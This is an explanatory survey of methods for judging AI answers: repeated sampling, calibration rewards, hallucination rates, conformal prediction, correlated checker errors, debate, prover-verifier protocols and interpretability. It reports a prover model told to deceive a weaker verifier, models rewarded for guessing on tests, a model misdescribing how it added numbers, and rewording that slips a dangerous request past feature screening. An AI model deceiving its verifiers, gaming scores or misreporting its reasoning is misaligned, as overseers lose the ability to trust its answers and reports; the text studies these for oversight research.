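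*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 198 graduate-level science questions, eight times each, and took the most common answer to each.

| The eight answers | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 142 | 130 | 12 |
| Did not all agree | 56 | 35 | 21 |

The unanimous answers were right 91.5% of the time, and the others 62.5%. Using only the unanimous answers would cut the error rate from about 17% to 8.5%, but would also discard 35 right answers. It would still let through 12 wrong ones, each of which the model had given eight times in a row.

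Checking whether just two answers agree works far less well. Sedoc and colleagues also tried having the model criticize its own answer and then compare it with one new attempt. This method approved the answers to 93% of the questions, but only 82.6% of the approved answers were right, hardly better than the 82.3% for all answers.

Counting matching answers is simple when the choices are A to D. For free text, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method in 2024 based on *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning:

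1. Ask the same question several times.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group, using a language model to compare them.
3. Work out the share p of the answers in each group.
4. Add up −p × log₂ p over the groups.

Suppose we ask a model ten times when Heawood found the mistake in Kempe's proof. Every answer is worded differently, but eight give the year as 1890 and two as 1891. Grouping the answers by year gives a semantic entropy of −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2), or about 0.7. It would be 0 if all ten gave the same year and about 3.3 if they gave ten different years. Without the grouping, the ten different sentences would also give about 3.3, and a fairly consistent model would look as though it were guessing.

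Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't expose a mistake that it makes every time, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. For example, a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in every answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, it always said 2 or 3.

### Training a model to state its confidence

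Since reinforcement learning can spoil calibration, an obvious remedy is to change what it rewards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) is about training models to reason about their uncertainty. One suitable reward combines the usual point for a right answer with the Brier penalty:

reward = y − (p − y)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and only −0.01 at 10%. If an answer has a chance q of being right, a model that gives q as its confidence scores q² on average, so it still gains from finding better answers. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, so the model can't do well that way.

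Training can also reward a model for *abstention*, or declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tried this on mathematics problems. A moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The right size for the reward depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

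*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to teach a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state a confidence that matched how consistently it answered. The experiment gave a negative result as originally planned, and worked only after changes made after the first results. Other researchers would therefore need to repeat it on new questions before relying on the result.

### Why models guess

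Chatbots often produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call *hallucinations*. Kalai and colleagues argue that these start in pretraining and persist because of how people grade models afterwards.

A model can learn to spell by noticing regularities, but some facts follow no pattern. A stranger's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from their name. People writing about birthdays mostly give dates and seldom write "I don't know", so a model that imitates their text will also give dates, even for people whose birthdays it never learned. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on these errors. They use Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

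A program could avoid hallucinations by looking up answers in a database and replying "I don't know" to every other question. But it would not score well on most tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

A model taking a test of 100 four-option questions might be able to answer 60 correctly and have no basis for answering the other 40. If it responds "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it will get about 10 of them right and score about 70, but it will also give about 30 wrong answers. Developers who choose or train models by such scores therefore favor models that guess.

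Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence threshold t in the instructions of ordinary tests. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a mistake costs 1 point, with t = 0.75 it costs 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and with t = 0.9 it costs 9. On the test with 100 questions, the model that guesses would score 70 − 30 = 40 at the 50% threshold and 70 − 270 = −200 at the 90% threshold. The model that admits ignorance would score 60 either way.

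The argument about incentives is convincing, but a better scoring rule can't by itself make a model's confidence accurate. A model whose "95%" answers are right only 75% of the time would still answer at the 90% threshold, losing an average of 1.5 points each time. The model would also have to follow the scoring rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a paper on openly available models, distinguishes in its title between declining to answer and following the threshold. A model that declines 30% of the questions whether the threshold is 50% or 90% is abstaining but ignoring the threshold.

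### What a hallucination rate measures

The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models 3,000 factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software, and lets them decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore leaves out every question the model got right and measures how often it answered the others wrongly. The figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

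| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, so the share of all its answers that were wrong is lower than 59%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the same rate was 11%. It got 58 of every 100 questions right and gave wrong answers to 11% of the other 42, or about 5. So it gave about 63 definite answers, and roughly 7% of those were wrong.

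Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which imply about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions. Opus answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but about 21% of its definite answers were wrong, so someone with a single answer and no way to check it has more reason to believe one from Carbon.

A low rate isn't evidence of knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B's rate of 8% is among the three lowest on the test. The rate also depends on settings. Carbon's is 4% at medium effort.

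Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67. It gets 79% of the questions right and about 12% wrong, so it answers wrongly on over half of the questions it doesn't get right. It still ranks first because the net score subtracts only 1 point for a mistake, as in Kalai and colleagues' rule with a 50% threshold. If the score subtracted 9 points for each mistake, the same answers would give Fable 79 − 108 = −29, while Gemini 4 Argon, with 48% right and 2% wrong, would get 30. The ranking therefore depends on the size of the penalty, but this doesn't show that Argon is the better choice for cautious users, because Fable might abstain more if the instructions announced the higher penalty.

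Developers can evidently change these rates. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% to 51% between one flagship model and the next, GPT-6 Astra, with a modest gain in accuracy. OpenAI's own announcement gave a much smaller "hallucination rate" for the same model. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that this figure was 4.2% in early versions of the announcement and 2% a few hours later. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the model's performance. Both figures are hard to compare with the 51%, because tests can use different questions and divide the wrong answers by different totals.

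### Sets of answers with a guarantee

People have to test the figures from all these methods before trusting them. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, includes the test in the method. It gives a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, instead of one answer with a percentage. It works with any opaque system that can score possible answers.

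Suppose a system gives a probability to each possible diagnosis.

1. Collect 99 past cases with known diagnoses that nobody used to train the system.
2. For each case, calculate a score: 1 minus the probability the system gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the truth surprised the system.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

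If the threshold is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A patient with 60% for pneumonia, 25% for bronchitis and 10% for heart failure gets the list "pneumonia or bronchitis". A patient with 97% for pneumonia gets a list with only pneumonia on it. For a numerical answer, such as a blood pressure, the score can be the size of the error, and the result is a range.

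The guarantee follows from counting. If the new patient's case and the other 99 come from the same source in random order, the new patient's score, calculated with the true diagnosis, is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The true diagnosis is on the list exactly when this score is among the 90 smallest, which has a 90% chance of happening, or possibly more if scores are tied. The expected *coverage* (the share of cases in which the list contains the true diagnosis) is therefore at least 90%.

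The guarantee does not depend on how the system works or how good it is, though a bad system gives long lists. It assumes only that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 cases was equally likely. A distribution shift breaks this assumption, for example when the 99 cases come from last year's scanner and the new patient's scan comes from its replacement.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 cases the hospital might have collected. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) is about how coverage depends on the cases used. With 99 cases, the threshold's true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 by about 1 point. It can be hard to set enough cases aside. Sedoc and colleagues left conformal methods out of their study partly because their science test had too few questions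 to do so.

### No guarantee for each patient

The guarantee of 90% coverage is an average over all patients. It doesn't give each patient a 90% chance that their own list is right, although a patient will naturally read it that way. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have ordinary scans and 100 have metal implants. A method that always includes the true diagnosis for the 900 and never for the 100 has 90% coverage. This could happen if implants made the system's scores so bad that the threshold fell just above the highest ordinary score. The guarantee also averages over short and long lists, so one-entry lists can be right less than 90% of the time.

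It would be better to have 90% coverage for patients with exactly the same measurements as the one in the room. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. More precisely, if the measurements vary continuously, so that no exact combination has a positive probability, then a method that guarantees 90% coverage at almost every combination, whatever the distribution of the data, must give ranges of infinite average length. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) traces this impossibility result to Vovk and colleagues.

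This is because a sample can miss a small group. For example, one patient in a million might be of a kind whose blood pressure is nothing like anyone else's. A sample of 99 patients will almost certainly include none of them, so it will look the same whether or not the group exists. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for these patients has to give them a range wide enough for their unusual values, even though the data give no sign of them. Any patient might belong to such a group, and the unusual values could be anything, so every range would have to be uselessly wide.

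Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee of 90% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 5% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to use a method with 99.5% coverage overall. That method misses 0.5% of all patients, so even if every miss fell in a single group of 5%, that group would still have 90% coverage. In general, for a permitted miss rate α and a minimum group size δ, this approach needs overall coverage of 1 − αδ. They proved that no assumption-free method can do much better, so protecting every possible group means giving everyone much longer lists or wider ranges.

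A guarantee for each group is practical when people name the groups beforehand. A hospital can collect 99 implant scans and 99 ordinary scans and calculate a separate threshold for each kind. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee, and the implant patients get longer lists because the system is worse at reading their scans. The guarantee still doesn't apply to each individual patient, since the lists could include the correct answer for every younger implant patient and omit it for many of the older ones.

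Splitting the groups further soon leaves too few cases in each. With 15 cases in a group, the threshold for 90% coverage is the largest of the 15 scores, so one very unusual case can make all the group's lists long. A group needs at least nine cases to have a threshold at all. With fewer, only a list of every possible diagnosis is sure to meet the guarantee.

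## Using other AI systems as checkers when nobody knows the answer

Conformal prediction and measured error rates both depend on past cases with known answers. For some questions, like how a new technology will change employment over thirty years, there are no such cases. People can still check whether an AI system's answers are consistent with each other, and have other AI systems look for mistakes.

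### Answers that contradict each other

A *consistency check* means looking for contradictions between a system's answers, which can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, if a system gives one tennis player a 60% chance of winning a match and the opponent 55%, at least one figure is too high, because the two have to add up to 100%.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looked for inconsistent answers in chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent boards. GPT-4's forecasts for some sports records went up and down over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. The researchers could tell that something was wrong without knowing the best move, the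 future record or the right decision.

A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one. Even consistent answers may all be wrong. For example, a system could pass the tennis check by giving every player a 50% chance.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measures how much these checks miss when two language models judge the same statements. It uses pairs in which exactly one statement is true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and its opposite. A model contradicts itself if it accepts both statements, but not if it accepts only the false one. Suppose both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those pairs they both accept the true statement too, and in the other 4 they both reject it. Someone who knows no arithmetic can tell from the contradictions that the models share at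 least six mistakes. The check misses the other four because a model that answers correctly also accepts one statement and rejects its opposite.

Across three sets of harder statements, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, but the contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on both statements of each pair. On these harder sets, most of the mistakes that the classifiers shared produced no contradiction. So if a checker has been trained to be consistent, its mistakes may be harder to detect.

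### When checkers share a blind spot

Suppose three AI checkers are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of questions. Now suppose half of each checker's mistakes are on the same 5% of questions, because of a shared flaw such as a popular misconception in their training text, and the rest are independent. Then all three are wrong on just over 5% of questions, about fifty times as many. Adding a fourth checker with the same flaw would barely reduce that figure.

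For two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation of ρ between their mistakes, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both error rates are 10% and ρ is 0.25, this gives 1% + 2.25% = 3.25%, over three times the 1% expected if the mistakes were independent. A correlation of 0.25 is realistic, since Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about that size between the models' written verdicts on false statements.

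*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes may therefore overlap more as models improve. A model that grades another's answers will accept the mistakes they share.

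Voting can discard a right answer that one of the models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a majority vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their mistakes was 0.391, so the panel was worth

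9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes

By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, and its best member was right on 71.8%. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94%.

Agreement among the models was still some evidence that an answer was right. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 290 of those answers (91%) were right. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority opinion of 100 people, and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "mistakes" may be defensible.

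You also can't work out how often all the checkers fail together from how often each pair does. Suppose three checkers are each wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and any two of them are both wrong on 4. All three might be wrong on the same 4 questions, or there might be no question that all three get wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17, or 5.2%, that every model got wrong. An estimate from the pairwise figures gave only 2.3%. An error in the answer key would also make all 67 models look wrong at once, so the true figure could be below 5.2%.

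In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, choosing checkers from different model families made little difference to how often both accepted the same false statement. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, this happened 8.9% of the time for mixed pairs and 9.8% for pairs from one family, although the correlation between their mistakes was 0.26 for mixed pairs and 0.36 for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared mistakes, and the rest depended on how accurate each model was. Replacing a good checker with a worse one from another company can therefore do more harm than good.

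A model's agreement with itself can be weaker evidence still. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined graduate-level science questions that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, had answered fifty times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

### Judging a dispute

People can also make the systems argue instead of counting their votes. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, then decides between them.

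Ideally, the judge will only have to settle a small part of the dispute. Suppose two systems add up 1,024 receipts and get different totals. The judge asks each for its subtotal after the first 512. If the subtotals differ, the judge searches the first half, and otherwise the second. After ten rounds of halving, a single receipt is left, and the judge can read it to find out which system was wrong there, without adding up the receipts.

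This works if one system has added everything correctly. If both misread a receipt in the same way, they never disagree about it and the judge never looks at it. Many arguments also don't split neatly into separate parts. A forecast about employment may depend on weighing dozens of considerations, none of which settles it alone.

In 2024, teams led by Akbir Khan and Zachary Kenton published early experiments on debate between language models. Khan's debaters had information that the judge lacked, while Kenton's team also tried judges that were weaker models than the debaters. Both teams compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc report in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half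 the time. Consultancy is easy to beat under that condition, because half of the consultants were trying to mislead the judge. Hammond and Adam-Day note that Kenton's team found a relatively limited benefit from debate over having the judge answer alone.

Later results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers five experiments with 507 people, and over 40 with language models, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the human judges, but its effects on weaker models ranged from significant improvements to losses in accuracy. With only ten topics, it is hard to say how far either result applies to other subjects.

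*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps with a narrower task, in which a weak model grades a stronger one's answers to produce training rewards. It also cites a 2025 comparison of several forms of oversight, in which debate had the highest success rate but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

Training the participants may help. Hammond and Adam-Day gave a small model, GPT-4o-mini, pairs of programs, one correct and one with a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. It had to decide whether each program met its description, using arguments from the larger GPT-4o. Its accuracy was about 11% higher than that of a small model trained to judge alone. Part of this gain may reflect poor training of the lone judge, which improved considerably when they changed the training method. They also warn that their approach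 trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one at least some of the time.

### A prover and a verifier

Sedoc and colleagues tried a method with one system on each side, which they modeled on interactive proofs:

1. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five short claims.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again. If there is no verdict after 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected.

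An answer passes only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it. The table combines figures from Sedoc and colleagues' paper and the later one by Zhang and colleagues. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and the set from Humanity's Last Exam has 513 harder ones.

| Test | Prover / verifier | Answers that passed | Right among these | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
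| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 108 | 93.5% | 51.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 85 | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 112 | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 158 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 268 | 59.0% | 31.0% |

The first two pairs separated good answers from doubtful ones very well, although the figures for Sonnet and Haiku are uncertain. The earlier paper reports that 77% of their answers passed and that 84.2% of those were right. The Gemini pair's 97.3% is less impressive than it looks because Flash-Lite also rejected 86 answers, 78 of which were right.

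On the harder test, a user would have gained nothing by trusting Haiku's approval. Haiku passed 134 of Sonnet's 417 wrong first answers (32%) and 24 of the 96 right ones (25%), a difference that could be due to chance. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this comparison requires knowing which answers were right, so a user with an unanswered question would not see the failure. Sedoc and colleagues are therefore mistaken in calling this kind of failure a warning sign that needs no ground truth.

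On GPQA, the method did provide information that asking the same question repeatedly did not. A stricter version of the verifier, which had to challenge every argument at least once, passed 107 of the 142 answers that Sonnet had given eight times in a row. Of those 107, 96.3% were right, compared with 77.1% of the 35 it did not pass.

### What the verifier has to be able to do

Sedoc and colleagues say that the verifier must be able to confirm good replies and spot errors before it runs out of turns. Zhang and colleagues turn this into conditions that people can calculate with. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the prover says, and the verifier must carry out the check correctly with a known probability. If a false claim would pass a perfectly executed check with a probability of at most q, and the verifier executes it correctly with a probability of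 at least c, the claim passes with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q)

Their example is an organizer checking an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them. If the organizer picks a requirement at random, q is 0.99. If the organizer makes a slip in one check out of ten, c is 0.9, so the bad schedule has a 0.991 chance of passing each check. It takes 332 checks to bring the chance of accepting it below 5%, far more than the 20 that Zhang and colleagues allow for. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss the conflict only about 1% of the time, if the slips are independent.

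Random checks are more useful when each one is likely to expose a mistake, as with Freivalds's test for matrix multiplication. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person who did five of these tests would have at most a 3.3% chance of accepting a false product, compared with 6.2% for a person who multiplied the matrices directly. But they assumed how often people make mistakes and did not test anyone.

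Most written arguments don't meet the conditions. They have no complete list of requirements to pick from at random, and nobody knows the chance that a question from Haiku will expose a false claim about chemistry. The percentages in the table therefore describe past results, and may not hold for other questions or for a prover that is trying to deceive.

Zhang and colleagues tested deception by telling Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each GPQA question. Haiku, the verifier, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defense should stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18, or 9%. The increase could be due to chance. But Sonnet was only following instructions, and a model trained to get past Haiku might do much better.

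### Recognizing a bad step in an unfamiliar field

All these methods assume that a checker can recognize a bad step in a subject it doesn't know well. This is plausible for some mistakes. A person who knows no chemistry can see that a calculation has lost a minus sign. But the argument "All copper compounds are blue, this is a copper compound, so it is blue" is logically valid, and only someone who knows of an exception, such as copper(I) oxide, which is red, can tell that the first premise is false.

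Sedoc and colleagues draw a similar distinction, and their results fit it fairly well. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked GPT-5.5's answers in every subject. In mathematics, where a reader can test many steps from the argument alone, 77% of the answers that passed were right, compared with 28% of the rest. In physics, only 33% of the answers that passed were right. There were only 37 physics questions, and GPT-5.5 found them unusually hard, so the verifier is not the only explanation for the low figure.

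Checking an argument one step at a time can also hide a mistake. In an old joke, nothing is better than complete happiness, and a cheese sandwich is better than nothing, so a cheese sandwich is better than complete happiness. Someone who sees only one premise has no reason to object, because "nothing" changes its meaning between the two. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

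People are vulnerable to persuasion too. In a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, a language model's explanations helped people work faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. In earlier experiments with human consultants, judges made many of their mistakes because the consultants obscured the relevant evidence.

### Teaching a model to check each step

Another possibility is to train a checker on examples of good and bad reasoning. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work out how many examples this would take. In the simplest version, people collect step-by-step solutions and mark the first wrong step in each. A learning program then chooses among N possible checkers, one of which is perfect. To be 95% sure of getting a checker that is wrong about at most 1% of new solutions, it needs

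(ln N + ln 20) / 0.01

examples. For a million possible checkers, that is about 1,700.

The guarantee covers only solutions like the ones in training. If a system is told that the checker rejected its seventh step, it can replace that step and keep trying until a solution passes. The new solutions may look quite different from the training examples, and the 1% figure no longer applies to them.

Balcan and colleagues therefore consider a stronger guarantee, under which, for 99% of problems, the checker accepts no faulty solution, however many times the system tries. About 1,700 training problems are again enough if each has only a few correct solutions, but somebody has to supply all of those solutions. If there are too many to list, and the training data contain one correct solution per problem, the number of examples their method needs grows in proportion to N instead of its logarithm. With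 a million possible checkers, the method could need hundreds of millions of examples, even if the checker may reject a tenth of the correct solutions.

Both versions need somebody who can solve problems of the same kind, and when nobody knows the answer, that person is missing. The nearest substitute is to test the checker on planted mistakes. A mathematician who can't judge a new argument could take 100 established proofs from the same field, alter one step in 50 of them, and count how many altered proofs the checker catches and how many sound ones it rejects. If it misses 20 of the 50, its approval of the new argument means little. If it catches all 50, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6% on its miss rate, but only for mistakes like the planted ones. A capable system's real mistakes may be much harder to spot.

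## Looking inside the model, and proving things about it

Someone who sees only a system's answers can't tell whether it reached a right answer for a bad reason. The best-known example is the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. People discovered that problem by reading a model.

In the mid-1990s an American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best. On one set of patients their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight and adds up the results. The project chose logistic regression anyway, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why.

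Another model in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to Caruana's account in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real because asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care. The asthma patients in the test data had received this care too, so a model scored better if it rated them as low-risk.

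The team knew several ways to correct the neural networks' predictions for asthma, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients. But they worried that they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got extra care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had also picked up the asthma pattern, but the team could find its weight for asthma and change it.

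### Readable models

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up separate scores:

risk score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each f is a curve that people can plot. The age curve subtracts about 0.25 for patients under 50 and adds about 0.35 for those 85 or over. The full model has 46 such terms and another 10 for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model was almost as accurate as they were.

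This model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but anyone can see that term and delete it. Reading the other curves revealed more oddities. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients got help sooner. The recorded heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or it was normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A hospital that entered a healthy pulse of 80 would therefore be using a part of the curve that isn't based on any data.

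In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user may not know which those are. Rudin also thinks people overestimate how much accuracy readable models lose.

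Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies that an imperfect explanation can still help scientists if they treat it as a hypothesis and test it. This fairly defends explanations as research leads, as in the aftershock study that pointed geophysicists to three neglected quantities. It is less useful to a doctor who must decide about a patient before the explanation can be tested.

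A more practical objection to Rudin is that readable models do well mainly when their inputs are meaningful measurements, such as a patient's age. Nobody has a short list of curves that can interpret scans or write computer code as well as a neural network, so for those tasks people have to either inspect the opaque model or use it without inspection.

### Which inputs mattered

*Feature attribution* gives each input a score for how much it contributed to an answer. On an X-ray, the scores form a map that highlights the areas with the highest scores. One simple method alters each input slightly and measures how much the output changes.

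Scoring an input by how much a slight change in it alters the output can mislead even in a tiny network. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Take the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the output is 1, and a slight change in x makes no difference, so x gets a score of 0, even though it is the only input and the output would be 0 at x = 0. Other methods compare the input with a baseline, and their scores can depend on the baseline chosen. With a baseline of 0, x gets all the credit for the output, but with a baseline of 3 it gets none, since the output there is also 1.

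In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for such maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, and made the maps again. Some methods passed because their maps changed. Others produced nearly the same maps as before, which mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture and so would outline a bird whether or not the network could recognize one.

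In a 2024 paper that Oh also cites, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that popular attribution methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a network behaves. Methods designed for a specific question do better. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether higher blood pressure would raise a patient's predicted risk can enter a higher figure and run the model again.

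### Reading the numbers in between

Between input and output, a network computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that detects one concept in them. To build a probe for cats, researchers record the activations for many texts about cats and many texts about other things, and find the direction in which the two groups differ. They can then measure how far along that direction the activations for a new text lie. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains that a probe's quality depends on the examples used to build it. A cat probe built from texts about pets might miss cats in a biology paper.

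A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* describes an example from the research lab Transluce. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Some of its strongest activations usually accompanied dates or Bible verses, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

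Activations are hard to interpret because a single one may respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to separate those things. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called *features*, and then uses that list to approximate the original activations. Only a few features are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

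The labels looked very promising in 2023 but have proved less reliable than people hoped. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) looked for rewordings that would change the 20 most active features in five small language models. Changing one word to a synonym left the equivalent of about 11 to 18 of the 20 in place, and rephrasing the sentence left about 5 to 14. In one example, rewording replaced features about growing a pathogen with features about workplace culture, so someone screening requests by their features would have let a dangerous request through.

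The models themselves are also sensitive to wording, so the features are only part of the problem. GPT-2, for example, changed its prediction of the next word after 21% of the single-word changes.

### Tracing how a model adds

*Circuit tracing* follows features through a network to see which ones affect which others and how they lead to an answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers used it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One produced a rough total of about 92, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95.

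When asked how it got 95, the model described a different method from the one it had used. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That is the method taught in schoolbooks, and anyone can check that it gives 95.

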